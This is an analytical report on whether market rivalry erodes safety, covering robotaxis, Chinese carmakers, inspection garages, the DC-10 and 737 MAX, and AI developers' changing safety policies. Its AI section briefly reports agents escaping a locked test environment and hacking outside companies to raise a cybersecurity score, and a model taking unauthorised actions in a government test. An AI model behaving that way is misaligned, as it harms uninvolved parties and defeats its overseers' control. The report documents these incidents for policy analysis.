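In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The person who was supposed to be watching the road was looking at a phone. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it had no safety division.

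Uber was well behind the leader, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Uber's cars were struggling to go 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo's averaged about 5,600. Differences in where the two companies drove and how they counted interventions could not explain so large a gap. Being behind gave Uber a reason to hurry, but the safety board blamed the inattentive operator and Uber's poor safety culture rather than its rivals.

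GM's subsidiary Cruise was much closer to Waymo. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. That October another car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of leaving the dragging out of its account of the crash. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and GM stopped funding the company's robotaxis in December 2024.

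Waymo's record looks much better. A study by its own researchers covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Though it leads the field, Waymo still had to recall its software in December 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in June 2025 with employees in the cars to monitor them. Its record is harder to judge because it asked regulators to keep its descriptions of crashes confidential.

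These cases fit the idea that followers take more risks, but they do not establish it. Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project and had a rich, patient owner, which could explain both its lead and its caution. Other companies were also behind Waymo and had no similar scandal, although most of them drove far fewer miles. A simpler explanation for Cruise's misleading report than its position behind Waymo is that it wanted to keep its permits, as a market leader would have too.

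### China's price war

Chinese electric-car makers have competed fiercely on price. After BYD, the largest of them, cut prices on more than 20 models, the industry's main association warned in May 2025 that the price war was squeezing profits and could harm product quality and after-sales service. The industry ministry backed the warning and said that price wars had no winners. In July, government departments promised more checks that the cars leaving factories matched the versions regulators had approved. Such checks could catch a maker that secretly put cheaper parts into an approved design.

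Regulators also raised the minimum safety requirements for every company. In 2025 China published a battery standard, to take effect in July 2026, that requires a battery not to catch fire or explode for at least two hours after one of its cells overheats. None of this shows how much the price war reduced safety. Officials had other reasons to oppose the price war, including the losses it caused car makers and their suppliers.

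### Who pays the tester

Ratings lead car makers to compete on whatever the tester measures, so the tester's incentives matter. The insurers that fund crash tests pay out when people are hurt, and they gain nothing by passing a dangerous car. The garages in New York and Chile are paid by the people whose cars they test, and they reported results less honestly when they faced more competition.

Barahona and colleagues propose giving each area a single inspection company, chosen by competitive tender, or assigning each car to a station. They estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31% higher than they would be with a single company. If AI companies choose and pay their own outside evaluators, new evaluators competing for that work could likewise make evaluations more lenient. Published ratings of AI firms avoid this problem if the firms neither pay for them nor choose who writes them.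 But even an unbiased rating would do little for safety if it covered only some of the risks, like a crash test of only the driver's side.

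## Aircraft makers: rivalry, certification and two sets of disasters

A government regulator, in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), must certify the design of a new airliner before its maker can deliver it. The customers are airlines, whose engineers and pilots can examine a design far more closely than a car buyer could. Expert buyers and strict rules that apply to every maker seem to have mostly kept competition from damaging safety. But in the 1970s and again in the 2010s, a maker racing a close rival sold a plane with a dangerous flaw. A DC-10 crash near Paris killed 346 people on board, and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes together killed the same number.

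Entering the market for large airliners costs so much that few companies build them. *Competition in the Wide-Body Aircraft Market* (Cabral and Kretschmer, 2001) gives estimates for the jets of around 1970. The first plane would cost $100 million to build, and the cost would fall by roughly 23% each time total output doubled, reaching $15.5 million for the 150th. Makers expected to charge $15 million to $17 million per plane. On these figures, the first 150 planes would cost about $3.5 billion to build, excluding design, and bring in about $2.4 billion. A maker that loses a few large orders therefore falls behind on cost as well as sales, and its rival can cut prices and win the next order too. As in the race models, the firm that gets ahead early wins a large prize.

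### Accidents fell while makers competed

Flying became much safer during decades of strong rivalry. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the rate of fatal accidents was 60% lower in the ten years to 2025 than in the ten years to 2015, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. Boeing and Airbus competed for orders throughout those years, so competition between makers does not inevitably outweigh the other things that keep planes safe.

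This does not show that competition made flying safer. Regulators, airlines, air traffic controllers and accident investigators all contributed, and the accident rate might have fallen faster if makers had competed less. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* gives much of the credit to each new generation of aircraft, though Airbus has an obvious interest in crediting new planes. If the paper is right, competition may have helped by giving makers a reason to develop them.

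The table shows Boeing's count of hull losses, meaning accidents that destroy a plane or damage it too badly to repair.

| Aircraft | Hull losses | Hull losses per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| McDonnell Douglas DC-10 and MD-10 | 28 | 2.98 |
| Boeing 737, the generation before the MAX | 23 | 0.16 |
| Airbus A320 family, original version | 32 | 0.17 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 |
| Airbus A320neo family | 1 | 0.04 |

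The older 737s and A320s competed directly for many years and have almost identical safety records. The gap between their successors, the 737 MAX and the A320neo, looks large but rests on only three accidents. If the two were equally dangerous per flight, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance of the MAX having at least two of the three. The case against the MAX therefore depends on what investigators found about its design, not on the number of crashes.

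### The DC-10 and its cargo door

In 1967 Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each offered airlines a three-engined jet a little smaller than Boeing's new 747. Many in the industry believed the market could support only two of the three planes. Both companies were challengers, since Boeing had overtaken McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed had little experience with airliners. McDonnell Douglas started three months after Lockheed but finished its first blueprints in six months, while Lockheed took nine. American Airlines placed the first order for McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 in February 1968, and Lockheed's L-1011 won the next three large orders. McDonnell Douglas could cancel the American order if two more airlines did not buy the plane within 90 days, but an order from United in April kept the DC-10 in the competition.

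On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the cabin floor above it partly collapsed onto the cables that controlled the tail. The crew managed to land with all 67 people alive. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended fitting a door handle that would not close unless the lock pins were in place, and protecting the floor in case the hold lost pressure.

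According to the FAA's own account, its staff then drafted an airworthiness directive, which would have legally required every owner to modify the door. McDonnell Douglas proposed sending out its own service bulletins instead, and the agency agreed. Fielder's *DC-10 Case* explains the decision by saying that a public directive would have helped Lockheed by advertising the fault, and that the FAA had a duty to promote the aviation industry as well as keep it safe. Eight months after the company issued its bulletin, several planes still lacked the changes, according to Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*.

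Convair, a supplier that worked on the doors for McDonnell Douglas, also kept quiet. Two weeks after the Windsor accident, its engineer Dan Applegate warned his managers in a memo that the planned repairs were inadequate, but they did not pass on the warning. Convair's contract said that if it raised an objection after the design stage, it would have to pay for the changes.

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door about ten minutes after it left Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control and everyone on board died. McDonnell Douglas's records showed that it had fitted a plate to stop anyone from forcing the door handle shut, but investigators found no plate. The French commission of inquiry concluded that the Windsor accident had already revealed all the risks and that nobody had taken effective action. The FAA issued a directive four days after the crash.

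Rivalry with Lockheed gave McDonnell Douglas a strong reason to keep the problem out of the news, but it explains the faulty design less well. Lockheed faced the same competition with weaker finances, yet built a safer plane. By 2000, Lockheed's L-1011 had suffered 0.77 hull losses per million departures and the DC-10 2.57, according to figures quoted by Cabral and Kretschmer. The L-1011 had four hydraulic systems, one of them with a valve that could stop a leak. The DC-10 had three and no such valve, and in 1989 an engine explosion drained all three on a United Airlines flight.

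Some of the danger was common to the whole industry. In 1975 the FAA ordered stronger cabin floors on the L-1011, the 747 and the Airbus A300 as well as the DC-10. The agency doubts that a directive in 1972 would have saved the Turkish plane, because the paperwork wrongly showed that the work was complete. We can only guess whether a directive would have led someone to check.

After the crash, customers punished McDonnell Douglas. Airlines cancelled orders, and TWA advertised that it flew only L-1011s and 747s. The company may have opposed a directive earlier because it feared this reaction, just as a close rival gave Merck more reason to play down the dangers of Vioxx. Lockheed didn't gain much from building the safer plane. Rolls-Royce, which made the plane's engines, ran out of money, and Lockheed's orders dropped while airlines waited to see whether the engine would survive. Both challengers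 lost heavily, and by the late 1970s the 747 had more than half of new orders.

### The 737 MAX

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the most complete public account of the MAX. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using internal Boeing documents and interviews with the managers in charge.

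In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an updated A320 with engines expected to use up to 15% less fuel. Boeing was planning an entirely new plane for the end of the decade, and the head of its airliner division told staff in January 2011 that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, called Boeing to say he was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Within months, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 after all. One analyst estimated that a new plane would cost about $10 billion to develop and an updated 737 about $3 billion.

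Boeing responded quickly, as studies of innovation would predict for a firm near the technological frontier, but it chose a smaller improvement instead of designing a new plane. A new plane might have been better and safer, but it would have arrived years after the A320neo.

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits close to the ground. The new engines were too large to hang in the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This made the nose more likely to tip up in some conditions, which can cause a stall. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian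 Airlines flight in March 2019, and everyone on both planes died.

#### Avoiding the simulator

Airlines save money if their pilots can move to a new model without training in a flight simulator. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing almost $400 million.

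The committee found that this goal influenced several decisions. In 2013 Boeing managers rejected a backup system for measuring airspeed, partly because it might have led to simulator training. The same year, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, since calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact." In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and FAA officials agreed without knowing about the increase in power.

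Boeing had evidence of the danger. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, whereas federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four. The pilot described the result as "catastrophic". In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the plane with that weakness.

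The airlines' expertise did not help them here, because they could judge only what Boeing told them about. They also wanted less pilot training. Drivers in New York similarly preferred garages that passed their cars, but the airlines did not know what risk they were accepting. A business choosing an AI model may likewise know a lot about software and still ask for fewer restrictions, because it does not know what they are meant to prevent.

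By January 2020, Boeing had put the cost of the two crashes at almost $19 billion. A company that cared only about profit should not have tried to save $400 million if doing so raised the chance of such a loss by more than about 2 percentage points. Other airlines also valued the saving on training, so the true threshold was higher, but the gamble still looks poor. Most likely, the decision-makers did not notice the danger, so the prospect of a huge loss did not make them more careful. The chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved the more powerful MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had reacted too slowly.

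### Was competition to blame?

The committee lists pressure from the A320neo first among its five themes, but the others concern Boeing's assumptions, its secrecy and the FAA's weakness as a regulator. Several of these problems could have produced a dangerous plane even if competition had been much weaker.

#### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA lets some of a maker's employees check designs on its behalf. At least four of these employees at Boeing knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they felt undue pressure. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another plane, the 787.

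This arrangement helps explain why nobody stopped Boeing, but not why Boeing wanted to hide MCAS. Competition was at least part of the reason. AI developers depend even more on their own employees to report bad news, because most have no regulator waiting for the results.

Certification also encouraged Boeing to keep updating an old design. The FAA treated the MAX as an amended version of a plane first approved in 1967. It accepted Boeing's argument that installing a modern system for alerting pilots to faults, common on newly certified planes since 1982, would be too expensive. AI rules that required full testing for new models but much less for updates could have the same weakness, because developers would have a reason to call new models updates.

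#### The 1997 merger

Boeing bought its last American rival in large airliners, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. Many former employees say financial managers then gained power and engineers lost it. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas to become Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing would be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm."

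If the merger was at fault, safety suffered after the number of makers fell, the opposite of what most race models predict. But the change in culture came from the people who took over, and a Boeing with two rivals might have hired similar managers. Much of the evidence also comes from employees looking back after the crashes. The previous generation of 737s has a good record, and Boeing built most of them after the merger, although it designed them before.

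#### Money and rewards

Competition can harm safety by leaving a firm without enough money to invest in it, but Boeing was not short of money. The committee cites research by the economist William Lazonick, which found that Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares and $17.4 billion on dividends from 2013 to 2019. That is about six times the estimated cost of developing a new plane. Yet in 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one set of tests on the MAX's electronics to save money.

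Deadlines and rewards both encouraged speed. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing gave the chief project engineer company stock after the MAX's first flight to thank him for keeping to the schedule. A monopolist might also reward managers for finishing on time, but Boeing had a particular reason to hurry because every month of delay gave Airbus another chance to sign up Boeing's customers.

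#### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. CBS News reports that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing and that eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. Any one of the bolts could have prevented the accident. Someone at Boeing's factory had put the panel back without them, and investigators told NPR that they still did not know who.

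The NTSB blamed the door plug blowout on Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers properly (*Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025). It also found that the FAA had not made Boeing correct repeated problems with its procedure for removing parts. The stated cause does not mention Airbus.

The accident makes competition seem a less complete explanation. By 2024 Boeing had long had its own rival to the A320neo, and two crashes had shown it the consequences of carelessness, yet its factory still made a basic mistake. Pressure to deliver planes quickly could be part of the reason, although a badly run factory can make mistakes without it. In June 2018, months before the first crash, a supervisor at the 737 factory warned his manager that schedule pressure was harming quality and asked him to consider pausing production.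 Boeing instead continued to increase its output.

The evidence suggests that competition from Airbus was one of the causes of the MAX disasters, and probably a necessary one. Without the A320neo, Boeing would have had little reason to rush out another version of the 737. Competition is a much weaker explanation for why MCAS relied on a single sensor. The plane already carried a second one, and Boeing could have connected both to MCAS from the start, as it decided to do after the crashes, while still competing with Airbus.

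### The same rivalry at Airbus

Airbus competed with Boeing for the same customers, and it too chose to put new engines on an old plane. Much of the difference in outcome came from the plane it started with. The A320 entered service in 1988, twenty years after the 737, and stands higher off the ground, so larger engines fitted more easily under its wings. It also has three sensors of the kind that gave MCAS false readings, so its computers can compare them. Airbus also launched its re-engined plane first, so it did not have to catch up.

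These advantages came from decisions Airbus made decades earlier, so they do not show that it was more careful than Boeing in 2010. The case illustrates how competition can be harder on a firm with an ageing product. Boeing was an incumbent with a huge market share, but it suddenly lagged in fuel efficiency.

Airbus's response to a later fault is a better comparison with the DC-10. In October 2025 an A320 flown by the American airline JetBlue suddenly lost height, and several passengers went to hospital. Airbus traced the problem to flight-control data that intense solar radiation might corrupt. Within a month it publicly told airlines to fix about 6,000 planes, and European regulators made the repair compulsory the same day. The announcement disrupted flights around the world and gave Boeing a chance to exploit the bad publicity. McDonnell Douglas and the FAA faced a similar choice in 1972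 and chose a quiet repair that airlines were not legally required to make.

### Airlines with thin profits and airlines that are new

There are too few aircraft makers for statistical studies to reveal much about them. Airlines are a different business, but there are many more of them, and they also have to decide how much to spend on safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) used data on 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents, and the link was strongest among smaller airlines. This resembles Keeley's finding that less valuable banks took more risk. But competition is only one influence on profits, and bad management might cause both low profits and more accidents.

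The evidence on new airlines is mixed. The United States stopped controlling fares and routes after 1978, and many companies entered the market. Kanafani and Keeler (1989), in *New Entrants and Safety*, found no sign that the newcomers were less safe than established airlines. But in 1996 the US General Accounting Office reported that newer airlines had higher average rates of accidents and incidents than older ones. Accidents are so rare that one or two can change the result for a small airline.

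Accident rates kept up their long fall after deregulation, even though it made airlines compete much harder. The government had removed its limits on fares and entry but kept its safety rules. This supports the idea that a common rule can protect safety when prices fall, but it applies more to maintaining and flying planes than to designing them.

### What new aircraft makers have shown

The main new challenger to Boeing and Airbus is COMAC, a Chinese state-owned company. Its C919 is about the size of the 737 MAX and the A320neo, and entered service with China Eastern Airlines in May 2023. Nearly all its customers are Chinese. In 2025 the head of the European Union's aviation regulator said EU approval would take another three to six years. Certification therefore slows a new rival's entry into foreign markets.

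Accident statistics will not show for a long time whether the C919 is as safe as its competitors. A new plane would have to complete almost 18 million flights without a hull loss before regulators could be reasonably confident that its loss rate was no higher than the original A320's, which is 0.17 per million departures. A fleet of 100 planes, each making four flights a day, would take about 120 years to do that, so regulators and airlines have to judge a new design by examining and testing it. AI developers have the same problem with rare disasters, and they also replace their models long before a useful record could build up.

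Bombardier, a Canadian maker of smaller jets, entered the market for larger ones in 2016 with the C Series. Boeing records no hull losses for it, so Bombardier did not win customers with a plane that soon proved dangerous. Bombardier struggled to pay for the project, and in 2018 Airbus took control of it and renamed the plane the A220. Neither the C Series nor the C919 is yet a good test of how incumbents' safety work responds to entry, because the C Series lost its independence within two years and the C919 has so far taken few customers from Boeing or Airbus outside China.

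## How leading AI firms changed their safety rules as rivals advanced

Investigators reconstructed Boeing's decisions from internal documents and interviews, but the public record on AI companies consists mostly of written policies, announcements and leaks. A company may behave better or worse than it has promised in its policies. There is also no comparison group, because challengers put pressure on every leading developer at once. The next best method is to follow each company over time and examine what else was happening when it became more or less careful.

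### OpenAI after DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model that performed almost as well as the best model OpenAI then sold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini 11 days after R1, but Altman had announced three days before R1 appeared that o3-mini would be out in a couple of weeks. His remark suggests that a strong challenger made OpenAI want to hurry, but the release of o3-mini does not show that the company cut its testing short.

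More direct evidence came in April, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its new models. GPT-4's testers had months, and one told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months. The Decoder noted that OpenAI updated its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, shortly after such reports appeared.

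OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says instead that testing became faster because the company was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests that could keep up. Automated tests are quick to repeat, but they find only the kinds of problem their designers thought of. To judge whether the change made the models less safe, outsiders would need to know what longer testing would have found.

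The same update contained a clause about rivals. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." It would first have to:

- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- announce the adjustment publicly;
- judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

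The third condition is easier to meet than it looks. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, a second one adds little danger, so OpenAI could truthfully say that loosening its own safeguards made little difference. The fourth condition would stop two companies with this clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But one challenger with very weak safeguards could release both companies from most of their requirements.

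The clause allowed OpenAI to loosen its safeguards but did not itself loosen them. Other changes in the update had no obvious link to rivals. For example, Fortune (2025) reported criticism that OpenAI had made testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, introduced the promise to pause that the company dropped in February 2026. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its rules could require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. An October 2024 revision still included a promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

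The company hoped that rivals would copy the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic's account of the 2026 revision (Anthropic, 2026). Competition may have raised safety standards here, though the British government was also asking AI companies to publish such policies before its November 2023 AI summit.

Anthropic explained the change in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, by arguing that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". But it added that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic acted on pressure it expected, and no particular release by a rival forced the change. The Chilean inspection stations similarly began passing more cars months before their new competitor opened.

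Anthropic gave three other reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Longer studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they finished.
- **Politics.** Governments had become more interested in economic growth and less willing to regulate.
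- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had judged its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

These reasons would have weakened the old policy even without a new challenger. But according to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" as well as a lack of regulation. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close outside observers believe the company broke its commitments.

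Some promises in the new version depend on what rivals do. The first two in the table apply to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. The last row follows from what the policy leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
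| All rivals with such a model, or close to one, have strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival's safeguards are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

The first promise resembles the race model in which a leader is only as careful as its lead allows, because Anthropic no longer has to wait once a challenger catches up. A secretive challenger could release Anthropic from both promises to delay, which apply only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every rival with one is careful. Anthropic has neither kind of evidence if it cannot tell what a new Chinese or American developer is doing.

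If Anthropic justified going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that rivals already create, it would have to publish an analysis of its competitors and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to govern the company. But its policy is voluntary, so Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, and it lists three more versions by the end of May.

### Holding back Claude Mythos

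Six weeks after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos, from general sale. On 7 April 2026 it revealed that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software.

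Anthropic's caution in April shows why a firm's written policy is a poor guide to its conduct. None of the four danger thresholds in its February policy concerned hacking, so the company was more cautious than those thresholds required.

Anthropic was also in a good position to wait. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of the trend. A company loses fewer sales by waiting when no rival can immediately sell something as good. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

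Scientific American reported that sceptics saw Anthropic's startling announcements as a business strategy, and pointed out that the company's call for a coordinated pause in June came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares. Calling a model too powerful to release also advertises it, and keeping Mythos from the public made it harder for rivals to train their own models on its answers. So withholding the model may have cost Anthropic less than it appeared to, though the company still gave up several weeks of sales to ordinary customers.

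### Training pauses after two sets of incidents

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

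OpenAI mainly cited the hacking incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The April 2025 framework allowed OpenAI to loosen some requirements because of a rival, but it also gave the company a reason to slow down by requiring safeguards during development, not only before release, for models at that level.

The company invested more in safety as well as becoming more cautious. It wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

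Anthropic made a similar announcement around the start of September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

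Both companies were preparing very large share offerings and risked losing customers to each other, so competition clearly did not make restraint impossible. But the pauses were short enough for the companies to absorb. Two weeks is about 15% of the leaders' 93-day lead over the best open-weight model in December. A six-month pause would have been a harder test of their restraint.

The incidents themselves may also explain the pauses. Neither company paused until its models had misbehaved outside a controlled setting, and haste may have contributed to the misbehavior. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Reports of an accident can also frighten investors and customers, so even a company that cared only about profit would have a reason to respond visibly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one leader's pause can encourage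 another's, but each of these companies had its own incidents to deal with, so the similar timing does not show that either was responding to the other.

The government was involved too. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that export controls made Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for weeks, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 and released it in stages. A delay that officials impose is weak evidence of a company's own willingness to wait.

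Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. By then many people inside the companies were asking for the same thing.

### The calls for a common slowdown

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing for several severe risks and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

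On 28 July employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures. The letter's central argument, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

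Competition for employees can reward safety work that customers cannot see, because employees can see it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. The evidence is one executive's recollection, and he has a stake in the story.

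*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) set out a three-step plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would seek agreements with rivals such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but the other two needed other companies or governments to act.

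*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would also admit evaluators and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both, also backed a slowdown. OpenAI postponed its share offering beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work.

At the end of that month, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The accord is voluntary and does not cover Chinese challengers, so it is far from a common rule. Trump had also made clear that he did not want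 a slowdown, writing in a post, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (quoted in Mills, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026).

Amodei asked for legislation in November. His essay proposes risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can build better AI, and slower development of frontier AI in general. He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then take the lead. Under his plan, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The company was therefore willing to adopt on its own only about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it wanted for all companies.

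### A shared problem or protection from challengers?

The gap between 14 days and 60 or more is what we'd expect if companies wanted to slow down but feared being overtaken. In most race models, a common rule can reduce danger much more than restraint by one company, which supports the same reading. A developer could sincerely fear a disaster, keep racing, and ask the government to slow everyone down. People outside the industry have accepted this argument. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who took the lead in writing three state AI safety laws said that coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

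Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. A safety rule can hurt challengers even if it applies to everyone. If audits and reports cost each developer $50 million a year, a company with sales of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with sales of $500 million would spend 10%.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and already did much of the testing it wanted the law to require. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the warnings came as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were eroding the American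 companies' advantage. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few powerful companies setting the rules for everyone, though he also has a commercial interest.

Both explanations could be true of the same company, and a company's support for regulation fits either. Other evidence would tell us more.

A fixed cost for audits burdens small developers most, while a speed limit at the frontier burdens the leaders most. If American leaders had to wait 60 to 90 days and Moonshot did not, they could lose much of a 93-day lead. A company that only wanted protection from Moonshot would have no reason to propose such a wait. But Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips, which hold back Chinese developers, and he could expect those controls to limit the loss.

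Anthropic's February policy says that regulators should avoid burdening smaller developers unnecessarily. New York's RAISE Act applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Lobbying to lower such a threshold or to ban open-weight models would support the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic says it has never sought a ban, but it did not sign a July open letter defending open models. Amodei has also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. A crackdown would mainly hurt challengers, although companies have an ordinary reason to object when a rival copies their work.

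A company's sacrifices before a rule exists can help show whether it sincerely wants the rule. Doing little on its own doesn't settle the question, because a sincere company that feared its rivals would also do little. Accepting a real loss is stronger evidence, since a company that only wanted to burden others would have no need to. Anthropic's 14-day wait and both companies' training pauses are some evidence of sincerity. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has given up revenue and "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to follow its mission, but outsiders cannot easily check how much.

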